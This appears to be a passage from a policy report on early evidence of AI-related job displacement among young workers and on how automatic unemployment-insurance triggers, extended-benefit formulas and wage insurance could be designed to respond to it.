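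Leibenluft wants better data on where displacement is happening. The most useful addition might be the share of laid-off workers who earn at least 80 percent of their old wage a year later, which no agency now publishes. States could report this a few months after each quarter, using the quarterly wage records they already hold. *Places versus people* built its histories from the same records. The measure would track recovery among the people the program is meant to help, without counting newcomers to the area. It would miss people who became self-employed, and states would need to share records to find those who had moved to another state.

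## Reading early signs of AI displacement

Americans filed 196,000 new unemployment insurance claims in one week of September 2026, the fewest since mid-July, as Vacar reported in *Unemployment claims drop to lowest since mid-July, though public anxiety remains* (2026). A trigger tied to a surge in claims would have stayed off. But payroll records from that summer show that employers had sharply cut hiring of people in their early twenties for jobs where AI can do most of the work, while keeping their existing staff.

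### The 19 percent gap

The most detailed US evidence comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*. They used payroll records from ADP, whose client firms together employ more than 26 million workers. Their main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and tracked employment in each from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

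Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 percent of its starting level instead of 110 percent). By the same measure, the shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025.

Of every 100,000 young workers in the sample in late 2022, about 57,000 worked in the two most exposed groups. By June 2026, those groups had lost roughly 6,300 jobs, while the less exposed ones had gained 4,300. Total employment in this age group fell by only 2 percent, so the 19 percent figure doesn't mean that 19 percent of young workers lost their jobs. Because the age group makes up less than a tenth of the sample, the change barely affects the overall job count.

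The employment gap between young workers in the most and least exposed occupations came from differences in hiring, and firms did not dismiss more people. Since 2022, young workers in the most exposed occupations have become less likely to leave their jobs, and this drop is at least as large as the one in the least exposed occupations.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused all of the gap. Education is the main reason for doubt, because exposed jobs employ more graduates, and graduates may have had a bad few years for other reasons. In a regression, the gap in young workers' job growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations is 18 percentage points, but it falls to 9 points after controlling for each occupation's share of college graduates. The pandemic explains less, because although exposed jobs boomed in 2020, by November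 2022 they had returned to their 2018–19 position relative to other jobs, and they have kept falling since.

### Why the studies disagree

*Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, also found that the change in France was in hiring. Since late 2022, permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations where AI can do or assist with the work. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29, and Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28 percent fall in junior hiring in office jobs. Terminations fell too, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms. An Irish government report reached a similar conclusion about hiring, according to Gizmodo's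 *AI is starting to show an impact in early career jobs*.

Official US records are consistent with this. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) uses matched records of employers and workers, grouped by state and industry. In the fifth of these groups most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent over ten quarters, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. Higher interest rates may explain up to a quarter of the relative decline. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic estimated in 2026 that the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 found jobs in exposed occupations had fallen by 14 percent, with no similar effect among older workers. According to a summary by State of AI, the 14 percent estimate was barely statistically significant.

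Other researchers found little or no sign of displacement. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined the government's household survey for June to August 2026. Recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly relative to earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. A broader rate that included people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed was nearly two percentage points higher, but it did not rise significantly either.

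The researchers disagree partly because they counted different things. *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026), a Dallas Fed analysis, found that the drop came mainly from fewer people moving straight into work from outside the workforce. A student who enrolls in a master's degree instead of joining an accounting firm is never counted as unemployed. Employment in exposed jobs can therefore fall while the graduate unemployment rate stays flat.

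Estimates of job losses also depend on which employers the data cover. From 2022 to 2024, the gap in young workers' job growth between the occupations most and least exposed to AI was 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 points in the Census Bureau's large household survey. The two sources show similar gaps, of more than 20 points, in professional, information and financial services. They diverge in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs growing faster than the rest. Changes in the survey's weights explain some of this difference. But some young people may also have found office jobs in schools and hospitals after private firms stopped recruiting, in which case the ADP figure overstates the loss across the whole economy.

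Finally, a general hiring slump hurts anyone looking for a first job. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over three years among young people both with and without degrees, and treats this as evidence against AI as the cause. That is a fair objection to blaming AI for the whole slump, but it doesn't explain why hiring fell further in jobs exposed to AI. The safest conclusion is that young people's hiring has fallen more in exposed occupations in the United States and France. It is still unclear how much of that difference AI caused, and how large the difference is outside the ADP sample.

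### What the trade indicators would miss

The trade indicators would barely reflect the accounting graduate's difficulty finding work. Firms don't file layoff notices when they stop recruiting trainees, and she has no job loss on which to base a UI claim. The unemployment rate counts her only while she is looking for work, and she is probably too young to be included in the employment rate for ages 25 to 54. Even a trigger that detected the hiring freeze would not help her if it only added weeks of UI.

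Unemployment insurance claims would be a much better early sign of displacement if AI began to cause large layoffs. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six large employers that had publicly attributed mass layoffs to AI. Before the layoffs, about 100 of these firms' workers filed claims each week. The number jumped in the week of the layoffs and stayed high for weeks afterwards. Roughly 58 percent of the affected workers claimed within ten weeks, after allowing for normal turnover, compared with a quarter of potentially eligible unemployed people nationally.

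The same project tracks every new claim in California by the AI exposure of the claimant's last job. It found no statewide rise in claims from highly exposed occupations through May 2026. These occupations accounted for 30.3 percent of claims in 2023–25, compared with 27.8 percent in 2017–19, but the difference was not statistically significant. Claims did rise in some smaller groups. Monthly claims from workers with bachelor's degrees in highly exposed jobs rose from about 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. In the San Francisco Bay Area, claims from exposed occupations rose by more than half and remained high.

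Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, which probably explains much of the 2023 peak. It does less to explain why claims were still high three years later.

The tracker also provides little information about the group with the clearest losses. The state agency that runs it leaves claimants aged 16 to 25 off its chart because their numbers are too small and noisy, according to EDD's *AI and the Labor Market*.

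### How exposure scores work

All of this evidence depends on a score for each occupation, usually built from a list of its tasks. For the version in the ADP study, GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes. A task counts in full if the model could do this alone, and as half if it would need extra software built around it.

In a hypothetical example, an insurance claims handler's job consists of 20 equally weighted tasks. A model alone could halve the time for six of them, and a model with extra software could do so for another eight, which count half. The score is therefore (6 + 4) ÷ 20, or 0.50. This puts the job just inside California's "high exposure" group, which includes every job that scores 0.49 or more.

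The second common score measures what people already use AI for. Anthropic matches conversations with its model, Claude, to occupational tasks. California's cutoff for high exposure on this scale is only 0.107. Some claimants fall into different exposure groups depending on which of the two scores is used.

A high score is not enough to predict what the employer will do. If software halved the time a claims handler needed for half of her work, she would need a quarter less time overall. An insurer with 300 handlers could then process the same number of claims with 225 people, or keep all 300 and process a third more. The choice depends partly on whether the insurer can sell more insurance at a lower price.

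In the ADP data, employment outcomes differ widely at the same level of exposure to AI. In the two most exposed groups of occupations, employment fell by 11 percent among people aged 22 to 25 and rose by about 10 percent among those aged 35 to 49. Whether people use AI to replace work or to assist it seems to matter more than the level of exposure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated these two uses of Claude and found weaker employment among the young only with the first.

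Scores are therefore useful for deciding where to look for displacement, but not for deciding who has been displaced. A trigger that measured job losses only in high-scoring occupations would also reopen the argument over occupation lists, because workers in every occupation near the cutoff would have a reason to contest its score.

### Where exposed workers live

From November 2022 to June 2026, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell in every region of the country, by 21 percent in the West, 13 percent in the Northeast, 9 percent in the Midwest and 7 percent in the South. The pattern is similar when states are grouped by how much their workers use Claude, with a fall of about 19 percent in the heaviest-using states and the smallest fall in the lightest-using ones.

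Job losses may hurt most in places other than those with the most exposed workers. In 2026 work discussed in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre combined exposure with signs of how easily people could move to other work, including savings, age, transferable skills and the density of the local job market. Most of the highly exposed workers scored fairly well on these measures. But about 6.1 million were both highly exposed and likely to struggle if they lost their jobs, according to the pair's estimate, which Brookings published. Most of them have clerical and administrative jobs, and they make up a larger share of employment in college towns and state capitals, especially in the Mountain West and Midwest.

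A regional trigger based on recent claims would have reached the Bay Area first, where software developers have many other employers nearby. An office administrator in a small state capital has fewer options, and if the state government automated its back offices gradually by leaving posts vacant, local claims might not rise for years.

### Newer sources of data

Four kinds of data could fill some of the gaps.

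AI companies control the usage data and decide when to release it. Anthropic published versions of its index of Claude usage in March and September 2025 and in January and April 2026. Claude's users lean toward software work, and Claude sorts the conversations by whether they replace or assist a worker. A state's usage could fall simply because a large employer switched to a competitor's model. Anthropic also has an interest in how the public sees AI's effect on jobs, and it could change the definitions or stop publishing at any time. The data can help show what people use AI for, but workers' benefits should not depend on them.

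Company surveys are slower. The Banque de France polled about 7,000 firms between late February and early April 2026, but the results did not appear until the September–October issue of its bulletin (Genre and Parpais, 2026). Two-thirds of firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI, but only 31 percent of those had seen productivity gains. Firms expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. The central bank has no obvious reason to distort the results, but firms might understate their AI use if admitting it could lead to a levy or a reporting duty.

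Data on job postings is available almost daily, mostly from recruitment sites and commercial data firms. AI World summarizes research by Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini Maasoum that combined postings with the résumés of 62 million workers. The research found that junior hiring slowed sharply from early 2023 at firms that had advertised for people to introduce AI, while senior employment kept growing. But advertisements cost little, and AI makes them even cheaper to write, so employers that wanted to look healthy could post more vacancies without hiring anybody.

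Payroll records are the best of the four, because an employer has to get them right to pay its staff. The Stanford team published June 2026 data in mid-August and now updates its main results monthly. ADP owns the records, supports the Stanford lab financially and may review the paper to protect confidential information. ADP's clients are larger than average, and job titles are missing for about 30 percent of the sample, though the researchers fill in many of them from the same worker's other records. In 2026 the researchers also changed their headline measure from a statistical estimate that adjusted for events at each firm to the simpler comparison behind the 19 percent. That was reasonable for research, but a law that releases money needs a formula that only Congress or the state can change.

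### Measures to add to a regional trigger

The quarterly wage records that states already hold could supply a better measure. They arrive late, but they are hard to fake, since a false report affects tax bills. They don't record occupation, so a state would have to use industry instead. A fall in young people's hiring should release help that doesn't require a previous job, such as training or a jobseeker's allowance, while a rise in claims should release extra weeks of UI. Four additions seem worthwhile:

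- **The number of people aged 22 to 25 hired each quarter, by state and industry.** Government records show a sharp fall in hires of 22- to 24-year-olds in exposed industries after November 2022, so this measure would already have been low in 2025. It has to be a number and not a rate. A firm that hires 30 people a year into a young staff of 100 has the same hiring rate as one that hires 21 into a staff of 70. In Tucker's data the rate had largely recovered by early 2025 because the workforce had shrunk.
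- **The gap in young people's employment between more and less exposed jobs, from payroll records.** This would have widened from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026. Private control of the data makes it better suited to prompting an official review than to releasing money.
- **UI claims by last occupation, region and education.** In California this would have shown no statewide rise through May 2026, but persistently higher claims in the Bay Area and among graduates from exposed jobs. Claimants choose their own occupation from a menu and nobody checks it, so the measure should never determine an individual's benefits.
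- **Unemployment among recent graduates, including those who want a job but aren't looking.** This would have shown no significant rise in the summer of 2026. It would serve as a check on the other three, although it misses people who stay in education because they can't find work.

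## Setting the trigger: threshold, time window and switch-off

Extended Benefits has had an automatic trigger since 1970, yet Congress has passed a separate emergency extension in nearly every recession since. The trigger has the parts any design would need: a level of unemployment at which extra weeks of benefits start, a period over which to average the figures, a rule for stopping, and a comparison with earlier years, which causes most of the trigger's problems.

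### The Extended Benefits formulas

The program has two kinds of test. One uses the insured unemployment rate, the share of workers in UI-covered jobs who are drawing regular benefits, averaged over 13 weeks. The other uses the total unemployment rate from the household survey, seasonally adjusted and averaged over three months. Most versions add a look-back test, which requires the rate to be higher than in earlier years as well as high.

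| Test | Threshold | Look-back | Extra weeks | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insured rate | 5% | At least 120% of the average for the same 13 weeks in the previous two years | Up to 13 | Every state |
| Insured rate | 6% | None | Up to 13 | Optional |
| Total rate | 6.5% | At least 110% of the same three months in either of the previous two years | Up to 13 | Optional |
| Total rate | 8% | As for 6.5% | Up to 20 | States that use the 6.5% test |

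Workers can collect at most 13 extra weeks, and no more than half the number of regular weeks they had. The second limit matters in states that have shortened regular benefits. Since 2013 North Carolina has paid 12 weeks to people who file when state unemployment is 5.5 percent or lower, rising to 20 weeks when it is above 9 percent. Someone who filed while unemployment was low would get six extra weeks, for a total of 18, fewer than the 26 regular weeks that are ordinary elsewhere.

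The insured rate also tends to fall in a long slump, even if nobody finds work, because people who use up their regular benefits are no longer counted. Suppose a state has 2 million covered workers and 100,000 of them draw regular benefits, a rate of 5 percent. If 15,000 use up their weeks and only a few new claimants replace them, the rate drops towards 4.25 percent and the state no longer meets the test, even though those 15,000 people are the ones who need the extra weeks.

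### A state stuck at 9 percent

The look-back on the total unemployment rate causes a similar failure, for example when a state's rate jumps from 5 percent to 9 percent and stays there.

| | Rate | Compared with one year earlier | Compared with two years earlier | Passes the 110% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year at 9% | 9% | 180% | 180% | Yes |
| Second year | 9% | 100% | 180% | Yes |
| Third year | 9% | 100% | 100% | No |

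In a labor force of 3 million, 270,000 people are out of work in all three years, a rate of 9 percent. The state would need a rate of 9.9 percent to keep its extra weeks of benefits in the third year. A worker who used up her regular benefits in the second year could collect 46 weeks in total, while one who uses them up in the third year gets only 26.

Congress faced this problem after the 2007–09 recession, when unemployment stayed high for so long that states were about to fail the test. In December 2010, it temporarily let them compare the current rate with the rate three years earlier instead of two.

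The look-back is meant to stop states that have high unemployment even in good years from paying extended benefits more or less permanently. Paying them for too long seems a smaller mistake than cutting off a state in the third year of a slump, because people in a state with chronically high unemployment also take longer to find work.

Anthropic, citing the economists Gabriel Chodorow-Reich and John Coglianese, argues for a benefit extension that is automatic and uniform across states, because the present triggers can fire late and unevenly. They are uneven because states can choose whether to use a test based on the total unemployment rate. If two states both have 7 percent unemployment, up from 5 percent, and insured unemployment rates of 3.5 percent, the one that has adopted this test pays 13 extra weeks of benefits and the other pays none. States have a financial reason not to adopt it,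 since they normally pay half the cost of the extra weeks. When the federal government took over the full cost in 2009, many states adopted the test, often under laws that expired when the federal money ended.

### Measuring the rise instead of the level

The economist Claudia Sahm proposed a different kind of rule in 2019 to start automatic cash payments early in a recession. Payments start when the three-month average of the national unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest three-month average of the past year. Because the rule measures the change in unemployment, it can start payments while the rate is still low.

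That speed produces false alarms. In July 2024 the three-month average of the unemployment rate reached 4.13 percent, 0.53 points above its low of 3.6 percent a year earlier, which triggered the rule. No recession followed. Unemployment had risen partly because more people, including recent immigrants, had started looking for work, and Sahm had warned that this might make the signal misleading.

The rule also misses slow, steady increases in unemployment. Suppose unemployment starts at 4 percent and rises by 0.03 points every month. It rises by only 0.36 points over any 12 months, so the rule never triggers. After ten years the rate is 7.6 percent, and about 6 million more people are out of work in a labor force of 170 million. The rule can miss a steady rise of almost 0.042 points a month, which adds up to almost 5 points in a decade.

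A plain threshold would eventually catch this climb. A 5.5 percent trigger would fire after a little over four years, and the 6.5 percent test in Extended Benefits after about seven. A rule with a longer comparison, firing when unemployment stood one full point above its low of the past five years, would take under three years and would not have fired in 2024. No current bill contains such a rule.

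This matters because the China shock was a slow one, and AI that mainly reduces hiring could cause another.

### Canada's regional schedule

Canada's Employment Insurance ties benefits to local unemployment in normal times as well as in emergencies. The program divides the country into about 60 regions and updates each region's unemployment rate every month, using a three-month average. A worker in a region at 6 percent or below needs 700 hours of recent work to qualify. The requirement falls by 35 hours for each additional point of unemployment, down to 420 hours in regions above 13 percent. Regular benefits last between 14 and 45 weeks, depending on hours worked and the regional rate.

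The schedule has many small steps, while Extended Benefits has one large one. When a region's unemployment rate rises from 8 to 9 percent, claimants there gain a couple of weeks of benefits, so an error of a few tenths of a point matters little to someone who already qualifies. But the same error can determine whether a worker qualifies at all. A worker with 680 hours gets nothing if her region's rate is 6.0 percent and a full claim if it is 6.1 percent.

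The survey can't measure unemployment in a small region to within a tenth of a percentage point. If it reaches 1,500 members of the labor force in a region where the true unemployment rate is 6 percent, the standard error of a monthly estimate is about 0.6 points. Averaging three months reduces this error less than it would with independent samples, because the survey interviews the same households for six months. A region's estimate could therefore cross the 6 percent line in both directions within a year even if its true rate stayed the same.

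The boundaries have caused trouble too. In 2014 the government split Prince Edward Island, which has fewer than 200,000 people, into a zone around Charlottetown and a zone for the rest of the island. Coworkers could then face different entry requirements because they lived in different zones. The split was unpopular enough that the government later moved to reverse it.

Canada's system would handle a local collapse, like the closure of the car-parts plant, much better than a statewide American trigger would. But it depends on a national program with a single set of rules and one large survey. In the United States, a regional version would have to run through 50 state systems with different benefits, using county figures that are partly modeled from UI claims.

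### The current proposals

OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, published in April 2026, proposes cash, training and wage insurance that expand automatically "when AI-driven disruption exceeds defined thresholds", but it gives no thresholds and names no indicator. OpenAI calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The phrase "AI-driven" is a bigger problem than the missing thresholds, because somebody would have to establish how much of the disruption AI had caused before the support could expand. That would bring back TAA's causal test at the level of the whole economy.

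Anthropic's framework of June 2026 uses the ordinary unemployment rate to define three tiers. It proposes preparation and wage insurance at about 5 percent, expanded UI at about 10 percent, and sustained income replacement above historical peaks. These are scenarios, not draft law, but the numbers would matter if anyone legislated them. The monthly US rate has reached 10 percent in only three episodes since 1948. After the 2007–09 recession began, the rate took almost two years to reach 10 percent, in October 2009, and stayed there for only a month. "Historical peaks" could mean the 14.8 percent of April 2020 or the roughly 25 percent of 1933. Anthropic wants extensions to start automatically and suggests also watching participation, underemployment, wages and labor's share of income, but sets no thresholds for these other measures.

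The most detailed design is the U.S. Senate's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (2025). It would drop both look-back tests, apply the total-rate test in every state and have the federal government pay the full cost. The number of extra weeks would depend on the three-month average for the state or the nation and would rise in four steps:

| Unemployment rate | Extra weeks |
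|---|---|
| 5.5% | 13 |
| 6.5% | 26 |
| 7.5% | 39 |
| 8.5% | 52 |

The bill adds a version of Sahm's rule. A national rise of 0.5 points would release 13 extra weeks everywhere, including in states where unemployment had not risen. If the 5.5 percent trigger was also on, a state would get 26 extra weeks instead of 13, and the higher steps would also get 13 more. Under the bill's wording, a state at 8.5 percent during a national rise could reach 65 extra weeks, or 91 in total. The bill would also count people on extended benefits in the insured rate, so that rate would not fall just because claimants ran out of regular weeks. According to a summary from the Office of Senator Bennet (2025), the bill's jobseeker's allowance could also last longer when unemployment was high. That would give the accounting graduate some benefit from a trigger.

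Senator Wyden's October 2026 draft succeeds that bill, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) describes it as doubling benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps, and Blake ties the 52 weeks to a rate of 8.5 percent. That would be 26 extra weeks, half of what the 2025 bill offered at the same rate. But the U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) has the same section headings on Extended Benefits as the 2025 bill, and its sponsors say it expands the earlier proposal. The 52 weeks in the news reports may therefore be the extra weeks alone, for a total of 78.

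Representative Greg Casar's bill of August 2026 also has a trigger, but it changes a tax rather than a benefit. According to his office's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), the tax on large AI companies would rise with unemployment and pay for public jobs. PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary on a site that tracks legislation, lists starting rates of 2 percent on tokens (the units of text a model processes) or 3 percent on transactions. The rates would rise once a broader measure of unemployment, which includes people who have given up looking because they think there are no jobs, passes 5 percent. Workers would receive nothing automatically, because states, cities and nonprofits would first have to win grants and hire people. The money would therefore arrive much later than extra weeks of UI.

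### A backtest: North Carolina, 2000 to 2004

North Carolina's unemployment rate averaged about 3.7 percent in 2000, 5.6 percent in 2001, 6.6 percent in 2002, 6.5 percent in 2003 and 5.5 percent in 2004. The state lost textile, furniture and other factory jobs to imports in these years, and the country went through a recession in 2001.

The table shows when each rule would have been triggered. The dates for the national rules come from the official monthly rates, as later revised. The dates marked "estimate" come from drawing straight lines between the state's annual averages, so they could be several months off, especially in late 2001, when layoffs jumped after the September 11 attacks.

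Each rule also needs time to take effect. State figures come out about three weeks after the month ends, and the 2025 bill uses only months for which every state has reported. Under the 1970 law, extra weeks of benefits begin in the third week after the trigger fires. The last column adds seven weeks, the average time states took in 2020 to start paying extended benefits.

| Rule | Month whose figures fire it | Extra weeks begin | First payments |
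|---|---|---|---|
| National rise of 0.5 points (2025 bill) | June 2001 | Early August 2001 | Late September 2001 |
| State rate of 5.5% (2025 bill) | July 2001 (estimate) | September 2001 | Late October 2001 |
| National rate one point above its five-year low (illustrative) | October 2001 | December 2001 | Late January 2002 |
| National rate of 5.5% (2025 bill) | December 2001 | February 2002 | End of March 2002 |
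| State rate of 6.5% and 110% look-back (current law, where adopted) | July 2002 (estimate) | September 2002 | Late October 2002 |
| Insured rate of 5% and 120% look-back (current law) | Probably never | None | None |

The insured test probably never fired because the insured rate is usually about half the total rate or less, which would put North Carolina's insured rate between 3 and 4 percent.

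Congress's emergency extension became law on March 9, 2002, seven months after the rise rule would have started the extra weeks. In the next recession, the February 2008 figures would have triggered the rule, but Congress didn't act until the end of June. However, the average only just reached the threshold in June 2001, at exactly 0.5 points above the low, and on the figures published at the time the signal might have come a month later. A law with a threshold like this needs to state how many decimal places count.

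A worker laid off on January 2, 2001 would have used up her 26 weeks of benefits in early July. The rise rule would have left her without benefits for about a month, plus however long the state took to pay. Under the current 6.5 percent test, she would have waited more than a year, and her claim would have expired by then.

Extra benefits can also end before laid-off workers need them. On July 30, 2003, the textile company Pillowtex closed and laid off about 4,800 people in North Carolina. Their regular benefits ran out at the end of January 2004, a month after Congress had closed its emergency program to new claimants. The state's unemployment rate had by then fallen to roughly 6 percent, below the threshold for Extended Benefits. Under the 2025 bill, the workers would have received 26 extra weeks, because both the rise rule and the 5.5 percent trigger would still have been on. Instead,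 their best hope was TAA, which required a petition and had a training deadline.

The bill's triggers would have switched off in the autumn of 2004, when national unemployment fell below 5.5 percent, though factory jobs kept disappearing. The rules would have worked in North Carolina largely because a national recession coincided with the import surge. Had the imports arrived in a boom, the rise rule might not have triggered, and the state's unemployment rate would have had to reach 5.5 percent without a recession pushing it up.

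### False alarms and missed shocks

GovAI describes a choice between overreacting, which could misallocate resources, and underpreparing, which could leave workers without support. The cost of overreacting with extra weeks of UI is fairly modest because only people who have used up their regular benefits can collect the extra weeks.

On the figures published at the time, the 2024 false alarm would have kept the 2025 bill's national trigger on from August 2024 until about March 2025. To illustrate the cost with invented round numbers, suppose that 150,000 people a month ran out of regular benefits and each drew ten more weeks at $450. The extra benefits would have cost $675 million a month, or about $4.7 billion over seven months. All the recipients would have looked for work for half a year without finding any, so the spending would still have been defensible.

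Two other drawbacks are harder to estimate. First, longer benefits may discourage people from taking jobs. Anthropic cites studies that found little such effect in the Great Recession and the pandemic, when jobs were scarce, but the effect could be larger when employers are hiring. Second, the stimulus does less good in a healthy economy. NELP's *The Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act Will Help Workers* estimates that each dollar of benefits produces $1.90 of economic growth in a downturn, but when the economy is healthy, much of the added spending would push up prices instead.

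The same tolerance shouldn't extend to every kind of help. A false alarm that triggered large cash payments to everybody, or the hiring of thousands of trainers on permanent contracts, would be much more expensive to undo. It makes sense to use a sensitive trigger for cheap, reversible measures and require a higher, more sustained signal for the rest.

A missed shock does more harm per person than a false alarm. A worker whose benefits stop in week 26 may sell her house or retire early, and paying her a year later doesn't reverse either. This is the main argument for using several triggers, any one of which can start the extra weeks. A level test catches slow increases, a rise test catches sudden ones, and a layoff notice catches job losses at a single plant that are too small to set off either test.

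### Small areas

The 600 layoffs in the car-parts town, which raised unemployment from 4 to 7 percent, would set off a county trigger. But in a county with a labor force of 2,000, laying off 30 people at a hardware store would raise the rate by 1.5 points, and an error in the monthly estimate might do the same.

Averaging over more months reduces noise but adds delay. If a county's true rate jumps from 4 to 7 percent, a three-month average reaches 5.5 percent in the second month and a 12-month average in the sixth. Six months is just about tolerable for workers with 26 weeks of regular benefits, but publication takes another five weeks. Combining small counties into commuting areas is probably better than using a long average, because it reduces noise without adding delay.

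Commuting areas also solve part of the boundary problem. The machine operator might live in a county next to the plant's, where unemployment has barely risen. A rule based on her home address would exclude her, so the law should let workers qualify through either their home or their workplace. Some people will still fall just outside the line, but they lose less if areas near the threshold get a few extra weeks and areas well above it get many more, as in Canada.

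### Gaming and the authority to change the number

Individual workers and firms can't do much to move a state's unemployment rate, but state governments can lower the insured rate without meaning to. When a state shortens benefits or makes them harder to apply for, fewer people claim them, and the state's trigger becomes less likely to fire. That is a good reason to rely on the total rate.

If the federal government paid for all the extra weeks of benefits, states would have no reason to want their triggers off, and some might press for revised estimates when they were a tenth of a point short of the threshold. The 2025 bill sets the thresholds in law but leaves it to the Secretary of Labor to determine the rate, including the seasonal adjustment. It also requires the Bureau of Labor Statistics to announce in each monthly jobs report whether the national rise trigger is on.

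Publishing the result every month makes it harder to ignore, but it also makes a number that politicians already dispute more consequential. President Trump dismissed the head of the bureau in August 2025, on the day of a weak jobs report. A federal shutdown that autumn stopped the household survey, so there is no unemployment rate for October 2025. The bill's trigger would still work because it uses the most recent three months for which data exist, though the average would then span four months.

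In Canada, ministers can adjust the indicator. In April 2025, as US tariffs began to hurt exporters, the government temporarily added a percentage point to regional unemployment rates for the purposes of the program and set a minimum rate of 7.1 percent for every region. This was a quick and useful response to a trade shock, but a different government could use the same power to subtract a point. In the United States, TAA approvals collapsed under the Reagan administration's stricter rulings, so it seems safer to let only Congress change a threshold and to limit the Labor Department to technical corrections, such as those needed when the survey's methods change. Congress could still suspend the whole trigger to save money, however the law is drafted.

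### Switching off

When a state fails the current test, its extended benefits stop for everyone at once, including people in their second extra week. The state then can't restart them for at least 13 weeks, even if unemployment jumps again. The 2025 bill would remove this ban but keep the existing rule that a period of extended benefits must last at least 13 weeks.

The bill would also let current claimants continue collecting for up to six months after the switch-off. Suppose a worker is entitled to 26 extra weeks and has used four when the trigger turns off. Under current law she loses the other 22, but the bill would let her collect them all. A worker entitled to 52 extra weeks who has also used four would collect 26 of the remaining 48, so the six-month limit would still cut benefits short for people in the hardest-hit states.

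The bill's national rise trigger requires more evidence to stop than to start, which prevents help from repeatedly switching on and off. It stops only when the three-month average has fallen for two months in a row, is below 5.5 percent and is less than 1.5 points above its level when the trigger fired. The state triggers start and stop at the same 5.5 percent, so help in a state that moved between 5.4 and 5.6 percent would keep switching on and off, slowed only by the 13-week minimum. Stopping at 5.0 percent instead would fix that at little cost.

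Proposals from the pandemic would have reduced payments in stages. The Senate Democrats' *American Workforce Rescue Act* would have paid a weekly supplement of $200 while a state's unemployment was between 7 and 8 percent and $100 between 6 and 7 percent, ending 13 weeks after the rate fell below 6 percent. Stages work better for a weekly supplement, where each step costs the worker $100, than for the number of weeks of benefits. Someone who enrolled in a nine-month course because she was promised 39 extra weeks could lose her benefits before finishing if the rate falls. The 2025 bill partly addresses this by letting claimants keep a higher step for the rest of their benefit year.

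A state could also require some recovery in the employment rate for people aged 25 to 54 before ending the extra weeks. After perhaps three years, the extra weeks would end unless Congress voted to continue them.

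## Choosing the payment: what wage insurance trials show

Extra weeks of UI stop when a worker takes a new job, even if it pays far less than the old one. Wage insurance starts at that point. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, found that TAA's version raised employment and earnings among workers who lost their jobs at around 50. But few workers collected it, and similar schemes in Canada and Germany achieved much less.

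### The formula and its limits

TAA paid workers aged 50 and over half the gap between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years, if the new job paid no more than $50,000 a year.

A worker whose pay falls from $48,000 to $38,000 receives half the $10,000 gap, or $5,000 a year, and reaches the $10,000 cap at the end of the second year. A worker whose pay falls from $110,000 to $75,000 loses three and a half times as much but receives nothing, because the $50,000 limit applies to the new wage. If the second worker took a job at exactly $50,000, he would qualify for $30,000 a year and reach the cap in four months.

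Because of this limit, a worker can end up with less money by taking a higher-paying job. Over two years, the $50,000 job and the benefit bring him $110,000, while a job at $54,000 brings $108,000. A job above the limit has to pay more than $55,000 a year to leave him better off. Hyman and colleagues looked for workers clustering just below the limit and found no sign of it, perhaps because few people get to choose between two such offers.

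The 2002 pilot had the same formula but much stricter conditions.

| | 2002 pilot | 2009 to 2011 | After 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most a worker could receive | $10,000 | $12,000 | $10,000 |
| Highest pay allowed in the new job | $50,000 | $55,000 | $50,000 |
| Deadline for finding the new job | 26 weeks after the layoff | None | None |
| Hours | Full time | Full time, or at least 20 hours a week with approved training | As before |
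| Could the worker also use TAA training? | No | Yes | Yes |

Congress never tied the dollar amounts to inflation. Prices have risen by roughly 80 percent since 2002, so matching the original buying power would now require a cap of about $18,000 and a pay limit of about $90,000.

Even after the 26-week deadline was dropped, workers had limited time to use wage insurance, because the two years began when a worker found a job or when her UI ran out, whichever came first. If the machine operator used up 26 weeks of UI and found work a year after the layoff, she would have 18 months of wage insurance left. With her gap of $10,900, she would receive about $8,200 instead of $10,000.

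### How it could shorten a job search

With wage insurance, a worker who used to earn $48,000 would receive $43,000 in a job paying $38,000, and $39,000 in a job paying $30,000. This should make her willing to accept some jobs she would otherwise turn down. It also gives her more reason to look, since any offer is worth at least as much as before. Both changes should get her back to work sooner.

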